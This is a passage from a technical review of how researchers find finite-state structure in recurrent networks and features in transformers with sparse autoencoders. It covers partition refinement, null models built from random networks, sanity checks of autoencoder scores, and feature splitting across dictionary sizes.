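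Noise also limits what a network can compute. Casey drew the corollary that recurrent networks with noise in their state can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof was faulty, and Casey's *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998) repaired it. Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces the power of a broad class of analog systems to that of finite automata.

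These results do not make a finite machine the best description of every network. Wiles and colleagues accept that their networks for n a's followed by n b's cannot be robust, but ask how much robustness matters. They note that linguists credit people with a competence for non-regular languages even though people make mistakes with deeply nested sentences. This seems a fair reply for questions about how a network generalizes to slightly longer strings, though it is weaker when someone wants a guarantee about very long ones.

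Stable regions are permanent only if the noise is bounded. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a large enough disturbance can push the network out of any region. Maass and Sontag showed that networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognize even the language of strings that begin with 0, because a network that has lost the first symbol cannot recover it.

Units with smooth activation functions can have such regions. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles built networks by hand with one unit for each automaton state and one for the answer. They set the important weights to +H or −H. If H is 4 or less, a unit's feedback on itself pulls its activation toward 0.5, and the memory fades. If H is above 4, the activation has two stable levels, which are about 0.04 and 0.96 when H is 7. Omlin and Giles encoded a random automaton with 100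 states and tested the network on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made no errors once H was above 6.3. They also proved that a large enough H keeps the states stable for strings of any length. In trained networks, by contrast, they note that internal states can drift on long strings.

### Refining a partition until it closes

Blair and Pollack developed a way to test whether a finite machine models a trained network exactly, without assuming that one does. Their method begins with the coarsest output-pure partition, which has one macrostate for the microstates that the network accepts and another for those it rejects. Wherever a symbol takes microstates in the same macrostate to different macrostates, the method splits that macrostate. It repeats this until no more splits are necessary, which never happens if the network's language is not regular. If the splitting does end, the partition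 is closed as well as pure, and Blair and Pollack prove that the resulting machine models the network exactly.

One of their networks had learned Tomita 4, the language of strings without 000. The refinement first split off the accepted microstates that were one 0 away from rejection. It then separated those two 0s away from those three away. Together with the rejected microstates, these three groups made four macrostates, and the refinement stopped at the correct four-state machine.

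A computer can't carry out these steps exactly on a continuous space, so Blair and Pollack rounded every microstate to the nearest point of a lattice. The refinement always ends on a lattice, because it has finitely many points, so they compared the results on a 200 × 200 lattice and a 500 × 500 one. The network is probably regular if the largest machine stays the same size on the finer lattice, and probably isn't if it grows sharply. They trained seven networks with two state units each on Tomita's original example strings.

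| Tomita language | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | States in the minimal machine | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 | still not regular after 10,000 passes |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 | still not regular after 10,000 passes |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 | 4 states after 400 passes |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 | |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 | 3 states after 600 passes |
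| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 | still not regular after 10,000 passes |

All seven networks classified their training strings correctly, but five had apparently learned non-regular languages at that point. Blair and Pollack suggest that a small network can fit sparse examples more easily with such languages. The network for language 4 became regular between its 371st and 372nd passes through the data. Its weights moved by only 0.004, but the largest machine on the finer lattice shrank from 2,564 states to 4. A researcher who looked only at performance on the training strings would have missed the change.

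Blair and Pollack say the test gives strong empirical evidence but not a proof. Rounding alters the dynamics the test examines, and the test compares only two resolutions. The network for language 5 shows the risk, since its machine shrank from 21 states to 7 on the finer lattice. A minimal machine with seven states cannot recognize the intended language, so this network had learned a different language that fit the examples. Its microstates formed no visible clusters, which means a scattered plot does not rule out a finite machine.

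### Whether training produces such states

During training, two of Blair and Pollack's networks came to behave as finite-state machines, but three others did not. Other experiments test more directly how states form.

Closure requires that an automaton's states can be decoded from a network's activations and that the decoded states follow the automaton's transitions. Michalenko and colleagues measured this in their roughly 500 networks. They decoded a state from the network, applied the automaton's transition for the next symbol, and compared the result with the state they decoded after the network had read that symbol. They report high accuracy after merging a small number of the automaton's states. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, the merged states handled the same pattern of letters at different places in the address.

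These merged groups are poor candidates for the network's own macrostates, because combining two states of a minimal automaton breaks either closure or purity. Michalenko and colleagues acknowledge that their merged machines are nondeterministic and accept strings outside the language.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe trained recurrent networks to report after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far was odd. They identified states without a decoder, counting two strings as reaching the same state only if they produced the same activation vector. This makes closure automatic, because a network starting from the same vector responds the same way to any later input.

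A network with 100 units, trained on all strings of up to ten symbols, first developed a separate state for almost every string, like the prefix tree in state-merging methods. States then began to merge. When enough had merged to leave a finite machine, the network's errors disappeared at all tested lengths at once, and it then worked on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of strings whose vectors had merged. In every pair, both strings had the same future outputs.

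Their explanation begins with two nearby vectors that should lead to the same outputs. If one of them already gives the right output, moving the other toward it also improves the other's output, because the network's output changes smoothly. Training can therefore pull the two together without any explicit reward for merging. In a simplified model, two states merge if their correct outputs agree after every continuation in the training data and

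C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Here N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the factor, below 1, by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances, and C depends on the architecture. The condition is easier to meet with more data, smaller initial weights and longer strings. The experiments fit these predictions. With too little data or large initial weights, the networks learned their training strings but did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols.

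The model also predicts that states for short strings may never merge. The final machine did have many more states than the two the task requires, and only minimization reduced it to two. Training can thus produce states that meet both conditions without producing the smallest possible set. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on randomly generated regular languages, but their model ignores interactions among more than two states. In a one-layer transformer, they saw the attention patterns merge but no clear merging in the hidden layer, so this evidence is much weaker for transformers.

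Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017), in *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, also found recurrent networks returning to exactly the same vector before any clustering. After they clustered the vectors, each symbol always led from a given cluster to the same next cluster. They consider exact repetition surprising, because two random real vectors would almost never be equal. But rounding can produce it in any network that forgets old inputs. If the one-unit network reads 0101..., its activation approaches an alternation between 1/3 and 2/3, and after a few dozen symbols the rounded values repeat exactly. That network's vectors still encode many earlier symbols, so an exact cycle on one repeated input does not show that a network has only a few states.

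To avoid conflicts, the network has to keep nearby states close over many steps. Cohen and colleagues attribute the lack of conflicts to continuity, which takes close states to close states, but the doubling map is also continuous apart from one jump and still separates neighbors. Noise during training may encourage the network to keep nearby states close. The clusters that Oliva and Lago-Fernández obtained by this method were robust to small disturbances, as Casey's theorem requires of a robust network.

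### Macrostates defined by prediction

Future-equivalence also has a probabilistic version, which applies to systems with no accept or reject output. Crutchfield and Young put two histories of a process in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. These states and their transitions form an ε-machine, whose statistical complexity is the information content of its causal states. Researchers have looked for related states inside transformers.

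*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* reports that causal states are the unique optimal states for prediction, and that any other optimal predictor is a disguised version of them. It also calls statistical complexity "an objective property of the system being studied". This claim is too strong if "the system" means the underlying dynamics, because the doubling map has a statistical complexity of 0 or 1.58 bits depending on how its state space is partitioned.

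Estimating causal states from data raises further problems. *Comment on "Inferring Statistical Complexity"* (2017) says that inferring this kind of complexity from measured data is very difficult and so far unsolved, and disputes the claim that the machine's states always form a partition. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* is more optimistic and mentions a successful application to fluctuations in the Earth's magnetic field.

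Causal states describe a single record, whereas an account of a network needs to connect macrostates with microstates. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions of a macrostate's future from past macrostates alone with predictions from past microstates. If the microstates don't improve the prediction, the macroscopic level is informationally closed. The doubling map fails this test under both cuts, because the exact value of x determines every later symbol. Its cells give correct odds only when the starting points are evenly spread, a property that Rosas and colleagues call weak lumpability. If all the points started between 0.20 and 0.21, the cell after A would always be B.

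Rosas and colleagues also define computational closure, which holds if merging states of the microscopic level's ε-machine produces the macroscopic level's ε-machine. They prove that informational closure implies computational closure, but not the other way around. Informational closure is also equivalent to their definition of causal closure, which requires every difference that matters to the future of the macrostates to be visible in the macrostates themselves. Causal closure guarantees something about the effects of interventions only if the researcher observes the whole system, which is rarely possible in nature but is possible in an artificial neural network.

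A system can have several closed levels, which Rosas and colleagues arrange in a hierarchy from fine to coarse. For example, suppose the automaton that counts a's in a cycle of four reads an a with probability 0.3 and a b otherwise. Only three of the 15 ways to group its four states are closed: keeping all four separate, grouping them into even and odd, or putting them all together. Grouping 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 fails because an a keeps the automaton in the same group from state 0 but not from state 1. The dynamics therefore rule out 12 groupings, and output purity rules out the one-state description, but the four-state and two-state descriptions both remain.

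This framework can miss computation in a network that reads inputs if the observer records only the macrostates. If a's and b's are equally likely and the observer records only "even" or "odd", the record looks like a series of fair coin tosses and has a single causal state. The framework therefore classifies the even–odd level as computationally trivial, although the automaton is tracking whether the count is even. Recording the input symbols along with the macrostates restores the two states.

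## Structure that is present before any training

A partition can be closed in an untrained network. The one-unit network was not trained, yet its four cells at q = 4 sort strings by their last two symbols. The cells, from lowest to highest, hold the strings that end in 00, 10, 01 and 11. Someone who found the same four cells in a trained network could easily attribute them to training.

One way to check is to apply the same extraction to a null model, a comparison system that lacks the structure in question. The usual choice is the same network with random weights. If the null model yields the same clusters or features, finding them in the trained network is not evidence that it learned them.

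### Clusters in random recurrent networks

In the late 1980s, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained recurrent networks to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small automaton. They ran a cluster analysis on the activations and attributed the clusters to training. But as Kolen points out in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), they had also published a cluster diagram of an untrained network, and its activations were already grouped by the most recent letter.

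Kolen then built a network with two units and no training at all. Each of the five letters changes its state according to

new state = g(W · old state + b).

W is a 2 × 2 matrix that is the same for every letter, b is a pair of numbers that depends on the letter, and g squashes each result to between 0 and 1. Kolen drew the entries of W and b at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ran the network on every Reber string of up to eight letters. The states formed distinct clumps, and a cluster analysis grouped them by the last two letters the network had read.

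These groups match the states of the grammar because the last two letters always identify the state. For example, BT leads to state 1 and PT to state 2, although T alone could lead to either. A researcher who saw only the cluster diagram could conclude that this random network had learned the Reber grammar.

### Why random networks sort strings by their endings

The clusters arise because each letter's update is normally a contraction, a function that brings any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. The slope of g is at most 1/4, so the update is a contraction whenever the squares of the four numbers in W add up to less than 16. The sum reaches 16 in only about 0.3% of random draws like Kolen's.

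Each letter therefore shrinks the whole state space into a region, and b determines where the region lies. After a T, the state is in the T region whatever came before. The T region contains a smaller region for strings that end in PT, which contains still smaller regions for longer endings.

An iterated function system, used to describe fractals, is a set of contractions that can follow one another in any order. The Sierpinski triangle, for example, comes from three functions that each shrink a square to half its width and move the copy to a different corner. Every point of the triangle has an address, which lists the functions that lead to it, starting with the last one. In a recurrent network, the address of a state is the input string in reverse, so strings with the same ending have neighboring states. Kolen found the same nested arrangement in a second type of network, in which each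 letter has its own W.

Kolen concludes that the most cited discovery attributed to the training of recurrent networks is "a property independent of its training". On this account, much of what training adjusts is the output layer, which labels each cluster correctly. Suppose the one-unit network must accept strings whose last two symbols differ. It can keep the same recurrent weights and accept whenever s is at least 0.25 but below 0.75, because the two middle cells hold the strings that end in 10 and 01.

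An ordinary output unit could not pick out those two cells because it has a single threshold, so the recurrent weights still matter. Kolen acknowledges that a network must arrange its clusters so that its output layer can read them. Networks usually start with small weights, which make the letters' regions overlap, and Kolen suggests that much of the training time goes into separating these regions.

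The argument also covers only tasks in which the most recent symbols determine the answer. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiňo, 2003) proves that a definite memory machine, an automaton whose state depends only on a fixed number of recent symbols, can approximate a contracting network to any desired accuracy. No such machine can recognize any of the seven Tomita languages. In Tomita 1, for example, a single 0 rules out a string however many 1s follow it, and membership in the other six can also depend on symbols arbitrarily far back.

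Kolen's mechanism therefore can't explain the eight clusters in the Tomita 3 network, or how van Rossem and Saxe's networks tracked whether the number of 1s was odd. Kolen's own network was also limited in this way, as its states for valid Reber strings covered much the same area as its states for random letter sequences. An output layer would have had difficulty telling the two apart.

### How much training adds

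Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much training adds to what a network has at the start. They begin with a bound for a network of N units, each between 0 and 1, in which every symbol shrinks the distance between states to at most C times its previous size, with C below 1. If two strings share their last n symbols, their states are at most Cⁿ√N apart. With 16 units and C = 0.5, ten shared symbols bring the states within 0.004 of each other.

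Clusters in an untrained network therefore work like the contexts of a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few. Christiansen and Chater named this tendency of untrained networks "architectural bias". A variable-length Markov model uses a longer context only where that improves the prediction. K-means has a similar effect, because it places more centers in crowded regions, and a region is crowded when many strings in the data share a long ending.

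Tiňo and colleagues clustered a network's activations, counted which symbols followed each cluster in the training sequence, and used the counts to predict the next symbol. The network's own update rule still moved it from state to state. They did this before and after training, using networks with 16 units and up to 300 clusters. One sequence recorded changes in a chaotic laser's activity, sorted into four symbols. The other came from a context-free language in which every 1 in the first half of a string requires a 3 in the mirrored position of the second half, and every 2 requires a 4. The scores below are the average surprise per symbol, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the score for giving all four symbols equal probability.

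| Source of the predictions | Laser | Context-free language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters of untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Output of trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters of trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, most of the predictive value was present before training. On the context-free language, training made a large difference, because no model that looks back a fixed distance can match symbols across strings of any length. Tiňo and colleagues calculate that no predictor could do better than 0.477 on the language, so training closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained networks and the best possible score. They recommend comparing every trained network with a Markov model and with clusters from its own untrained state.

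They also consider the untrained clusters "meaningful". This is compatible with Kolen's position, because the clusters hold real information about the input, but that information is not evidence of learning. Some engineers rely on this information. *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, describes echo state machines, which leave the recurrent part of the network random and train only the output layer.

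### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers who apply a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a language model have no known grammar to compare the SAE's features with, so they rely on scores. One is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. Another is auto-interpretability, in which a language model describes what the passages that strongly activate a feature have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the score measures how good the predictions are.

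Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the residual stream of the ordinary model and of four altered versions. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that a transformer first uses to represent each token.

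| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | random | random |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | trained | random |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Noise control | a new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

In the re-randomized versions, the random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. In the noise control, a word such as "coffee" gets a different vector every time it appears, so the network receives no consistent information about the text.

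Heap and colleagues sampled 100 dictionary entries from each SAE. A language model then judged, from an entry's description, whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the entry. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 model did, perhaps because they keep the scale of the trained weights. They therefore retain a little of the effect of training, which makes them a more demanding null model.

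The scores do separate trained from random networks in some settings. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, and that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare. SAEs extract features that are rarely active, so they can find words in any network that passes along information about its input words.

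A simplified calculation shows how a random network could preserve features that an SAE can find. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, the kind of sparse sum that an SAE looks for, where z contains the features' activations and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The same features are active in the same amounts, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE that could find them before may still find them. In that case the features are real properties of the text and the activations do represent them, but finding them doesn't show that the network learned them or uses them.

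Heap and colleagues also found evidence for another explanation, that a random network may itself create some of the sparse structure that an SAE finds. When they passed data through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with fewer active entries, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

### What the scores miss

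One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each dictionary entry, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated how its activation was distributed over tokens. The entropy of this distribution is zero if the entry responds to a single token, such as "the", and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models, but tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in this way, so the random models' entries mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

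This may explain why auto-interpretability scores can be high for a random network. An entry that responds only to "the" is among the easiest to describe, and the score doesn't adjust for difficulty. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but similarly attributed them partly to the scoring procedure.

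Token entropy is not a sufficient test either. It was consistently high in the noise control, where the activations had no stable relation to the tokens. An entry that responds to many tokens could be abstract or meaningless, so high entropy is informative only if the entry also has a good description. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not measure abstractness directly, and do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond single tokens in trained models.

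### Autoencoders with random parts

An SAE is itself a trained network, so it needs null models of its own. It has an encoder, which computes how active each dictionary entry is, and a decoder, which holds the directions of the entries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models intact and restricted what the SAE could learn, in three ways:

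- Frozen decoder: the dictionary entries keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each entry can turn, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: each entry responds to a random direction in the activations, and only its threshold and its decoder direction can change.

They added two scores to explained variance and auto-interpretability. Sparse probing measures how well the single most useful entry predicts a property of the text, such as whether a review is positive. Causal editing measures whether changing the entries can alter one fact in the model's output without altering others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating Paris with the French language.

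Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with random parts "match" fully trained ones. In their main comparison, the SAEs with random parts score 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the fully trained ones. The sparse probing and causal editing scores come from the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of the model Gemma-2-2B.

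| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 came from the SAE with a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the one with a soft-frozen decoder, so no single restricted SAE matched the trained one on both scores. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each score, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of sparse probing and 20 of causal editing. Each test compared only three runs with three others, so the tests that found no significant difference are weak evidence that the SAEs are equal. "Match" is therefore too strong, but some scores still fall surprisingly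 little when large parts of the SAE are random.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues chose it because the entries of an ordinary SAE had barely turned after 5% of its training, when explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They correctly calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any given feature, but an entry can turn partway toward the feature. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. An entry can therefore keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

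Their results under tighter limits suggest that this freedom matters for causal editing. The causal editing score was 0.73 when the minimum cosine was 0.8, 0.71 at 0.9 and 0.68 at 0.95, but only 0.56 when the entries could not turn. Sparse probing scores showed no such trend (0.66, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.67), so sparse probing seems to depend very little on whether the SAE learned its directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

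The causal editing score is also hard to interpret near 0.5, because it averages whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail the first test and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which left little room for the random ones to do worse. One SAE with a frozen decoder reconstructed nothing and was at chance on sparse probing, yet still scored 0.485 on causal editing.

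### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence against explained variance, because they also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs ideal settings for this data, with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active at a time.

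In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common. TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active entries for each data point, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK came close to only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

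A dictionary can therefore reconstruct data well without containing the directions that generated the data. TopK's success shows that SAEs don't inherently fail in this way. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where TopK SAEs with random parts again stayed close to the fully trained SAE. Heap and colleagues also used TopK SAEs, so their results can't come from the weakness of the other three designs. The figure of 7 to 9% is not an estimate for language models, because their features need not be independent random directions.

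### Scores that pass a null test

If a score cannot separate a trained SAE from a partly random one, the SAE may have learned little, or the score may be poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection, and found two that should not be used at all. Targeted probe perturbation removes the entries most important for recognizing one category and measures whether this harms recognition of that category more than recognition of others. Spurious correlation removal deletes entries to correct a deliberately biased classifier. With 500 entries removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

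Chanin also scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On the single-entry version of sparse probing, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 for a comparison of single runs to be reliable. This measurement used the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as the table above, where the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, so the threshold does not apply exactly, but the test may be too noisy to detect a real difference of this size. In a newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

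*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces scores for image models designed with this problem in mind. The method first matches dictionary entries to attributes that people have labeled in photographs. It then uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. Entries matched to stripes should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear. Of all the scores the paper evaluated, only its matching and switching scores reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.

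Klotz and colleagues also report the matching score after subtracting what an untrained SAE of the same size achieves. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly compares the agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds with the level for random dictionaries. In some runs with limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving while agreement was still within 1.5% of that level.

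These comparisons use untrained SAEs, not untrained image or language models. An SAE that passes has learned something about the activations it was trained on, but Heap and colleagues found that activations can have interpretable structure even when the model is untrained. To show that the striped-belly entries come from the image model's training, Klotz and colleagues would also have to train an SAE on a randomly initialized image model and find that its entries fail the same test.

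## Features in transformers as a division of activation space

Every entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is active for some activation vectors and inactive for the rest, so each entry defines a boundary in activation space. The researcher's settings affect where these boundaries fall, much as the number of intervals q does in automaton extraction. Even if an SAE passes every null test, another SAE trained on the same activations with other settings may produce a different list of features.

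### The regions of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder computes a score w · h + b for each dictionary entry, where h is the activation vector and w and b are a direction and a number learned for that entry. In the basic design, ReLU, an entry is active when its score is above zero, and its activation equals the score. The vectors that score exactly zero form a flat boundary that divides activation space in two. JumpReLU raises the threshold above zero. TopK keeps the K highest scores for each vector and sets the others to zero, so its boundaries lie where two scores tie.

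Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions, one for each set of entries that can be active at once. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that the regions are convex, meaning a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. Within a region, the reconstruction is a fixed linear function of h plus a constant. Crossing a boundary changes the set of active entries and therefore the function.

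The link to clustering is clearest in a TopK SAE with K = 1. Because

‖h − w‖² = ‖h‖² − 2w · h + ‖w‖²,

the entry with the highest score is also the one with the smallest value of ‖h − w‖² − (‖w‖² + 2b). Each vector therefore goes to the nearest w, after an adjustment that differs between entries. K-means uses the same rule without the adjustment and then replaces every vector in a cluster with the cluster's center. Budd and colleagues accordingly describe SAEs as a generalization of k-means, in which the output can vary within a region and one dictionary serves many regions.

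Suppose a model's activations for some concept lie evenly on a circle. A TopK SAE with K = 1 and evenly spaced dictionary entries divides the circle into equal arcs and replaces each point with its projection onto the entry for that arc.

| Entries | Size of each arc | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 71% |
| 6 | 60° | 91% |
| 12 | 30° | 98% |
| 24 | 15° | 99.4% |

Each doubling of the number of entries cuts the remaining error to roughly a quarter, and the circle has no property that makes one number correct. Rotating the whole dictionary moves every boundary but leaves the variance explained unchanged. If K is 2, four entries pointing north, south, east and west reconstruct the circle perfectly, as do the same four entries rotated together by any angle.

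### Differences from automaton extraction

Dictionary size and sparsity thus have the same role as q, but an SAE discards less information than a grid does. An extracted automaton records only which cell a microstate is in, whereas an SAE also records how active each entry is. A researcher who then describes an entry simply as "on" or "off" discards that extra information.

Features also overlap, unlike the macrostates of an automaton, since a token can activate dozens of dictionary entries. With 16,384 entries and K = 64, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible sets of active entries, so two tokens will rarely activate the same set. Researchers therefore usually study one entry at a time, and each entry corresponds to a large region of activation space that overlaps many others.

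The most important difference is that an SAE has no transition rule. It describes the activations at one place in the model but not what they lead to. SAE training therefore cannot correct a bad partition by using conflicting transitions, which is how CrySSMEx does it, and it has no counterpart to minimization.

### Chains of features that resemble an automaton

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) come closest to the older work on state machines. They trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found groups of features that they compare to finite state automata. In these groups, one feature raises the probability of certain tokens, and another feature becomes active when one of those tokens appears in the input.

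The simplest chain is a loop with one feature, such as a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The feature makes more base64 text likely, and that text activates the feature again. A chain with two features produces names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with one feature active on the capitalized words and the other on the underscores. A chain with four features produces simple HTML.

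These chains run through the text the model writes, not through an internal state that the model carries forward. Bricken and colleagues point out that the chains arise because real text contains such patterns, not because the features learned to work together. The diagrams also depend on the dictionary. All these examples except a memorized legal phrase come from the smallest dictionary, which has 512 entries, and the researchers expect more complex systems in larger ones. Their HTML diagram leaves out what happens after the model writes a token like "href".

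The automata-theory test for equal states can help to judge whether a feature that splits in a larger dictionary does so along a distinction the model makes. The single base64 feature became three in a dictionary with 4,096 entries, including one for letters and one for digits. The digit feature gives much less support to another digit coming next, because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The two features lead to different outputs, so this split passes the test. The test is easy to apply here because the model has only one layer, so an entry's effect on the output is almost direct. In a deeper model, later layers can change or cancel that effect.

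### Dictionary size and the list of features

In feature splitting, one feature becomes several as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary summarizes and a larger one shows in more detail. On this view, choosing the wrong size does little harm. They also consider theories in which there is no correct number of features.

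Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the idea of an ideal set. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it breaks down into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and doubled the dictionary size each time. Five of the eight show the trend:

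| Dictionary size | Average number of active entries | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

The error keeps falling, and no size stands out as the place to stop.

To find out what the larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues inserted their entries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. Adding an entry tends to improve the reconstruction if its cosine with everything in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. Such entries carry information that the smaller SAE lacks, so small dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarse. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was an entry for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts had a cosine of only about 0.3.

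Other entries in the larger dictionaries resemble several entries in a smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while one with nine can have an entry for each combination. The sparsity penalty is lower for the combinations. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, perfect reconstruction with the two separate entries requires activations that add up to 2. With a single entry of length 1 that points halfway between them, it requires an activation of √2 (about 1.41).

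Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary entries of the first. The meta-SAE described each entry with about four of its own 2,304 entries. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. Given the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

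This is good evidence that many entries in large dictionaries are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the parts are the model's basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation among the entries, and the researchers also had to choose its size.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe a related problem called absorption, which they credit to Chanin and colleagues. A dictionary may have a general entry for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". If the "lion" entry also includes the direction for the initial L, the general entry can stay inactive on "lion", so one fewer entry is active. The general entry's region then has a gap at "lion", and anyone using that entry to detect words that start with L would miss it.

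Training SAEs on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often scored better on absorption.

### Disagreement between random seeds

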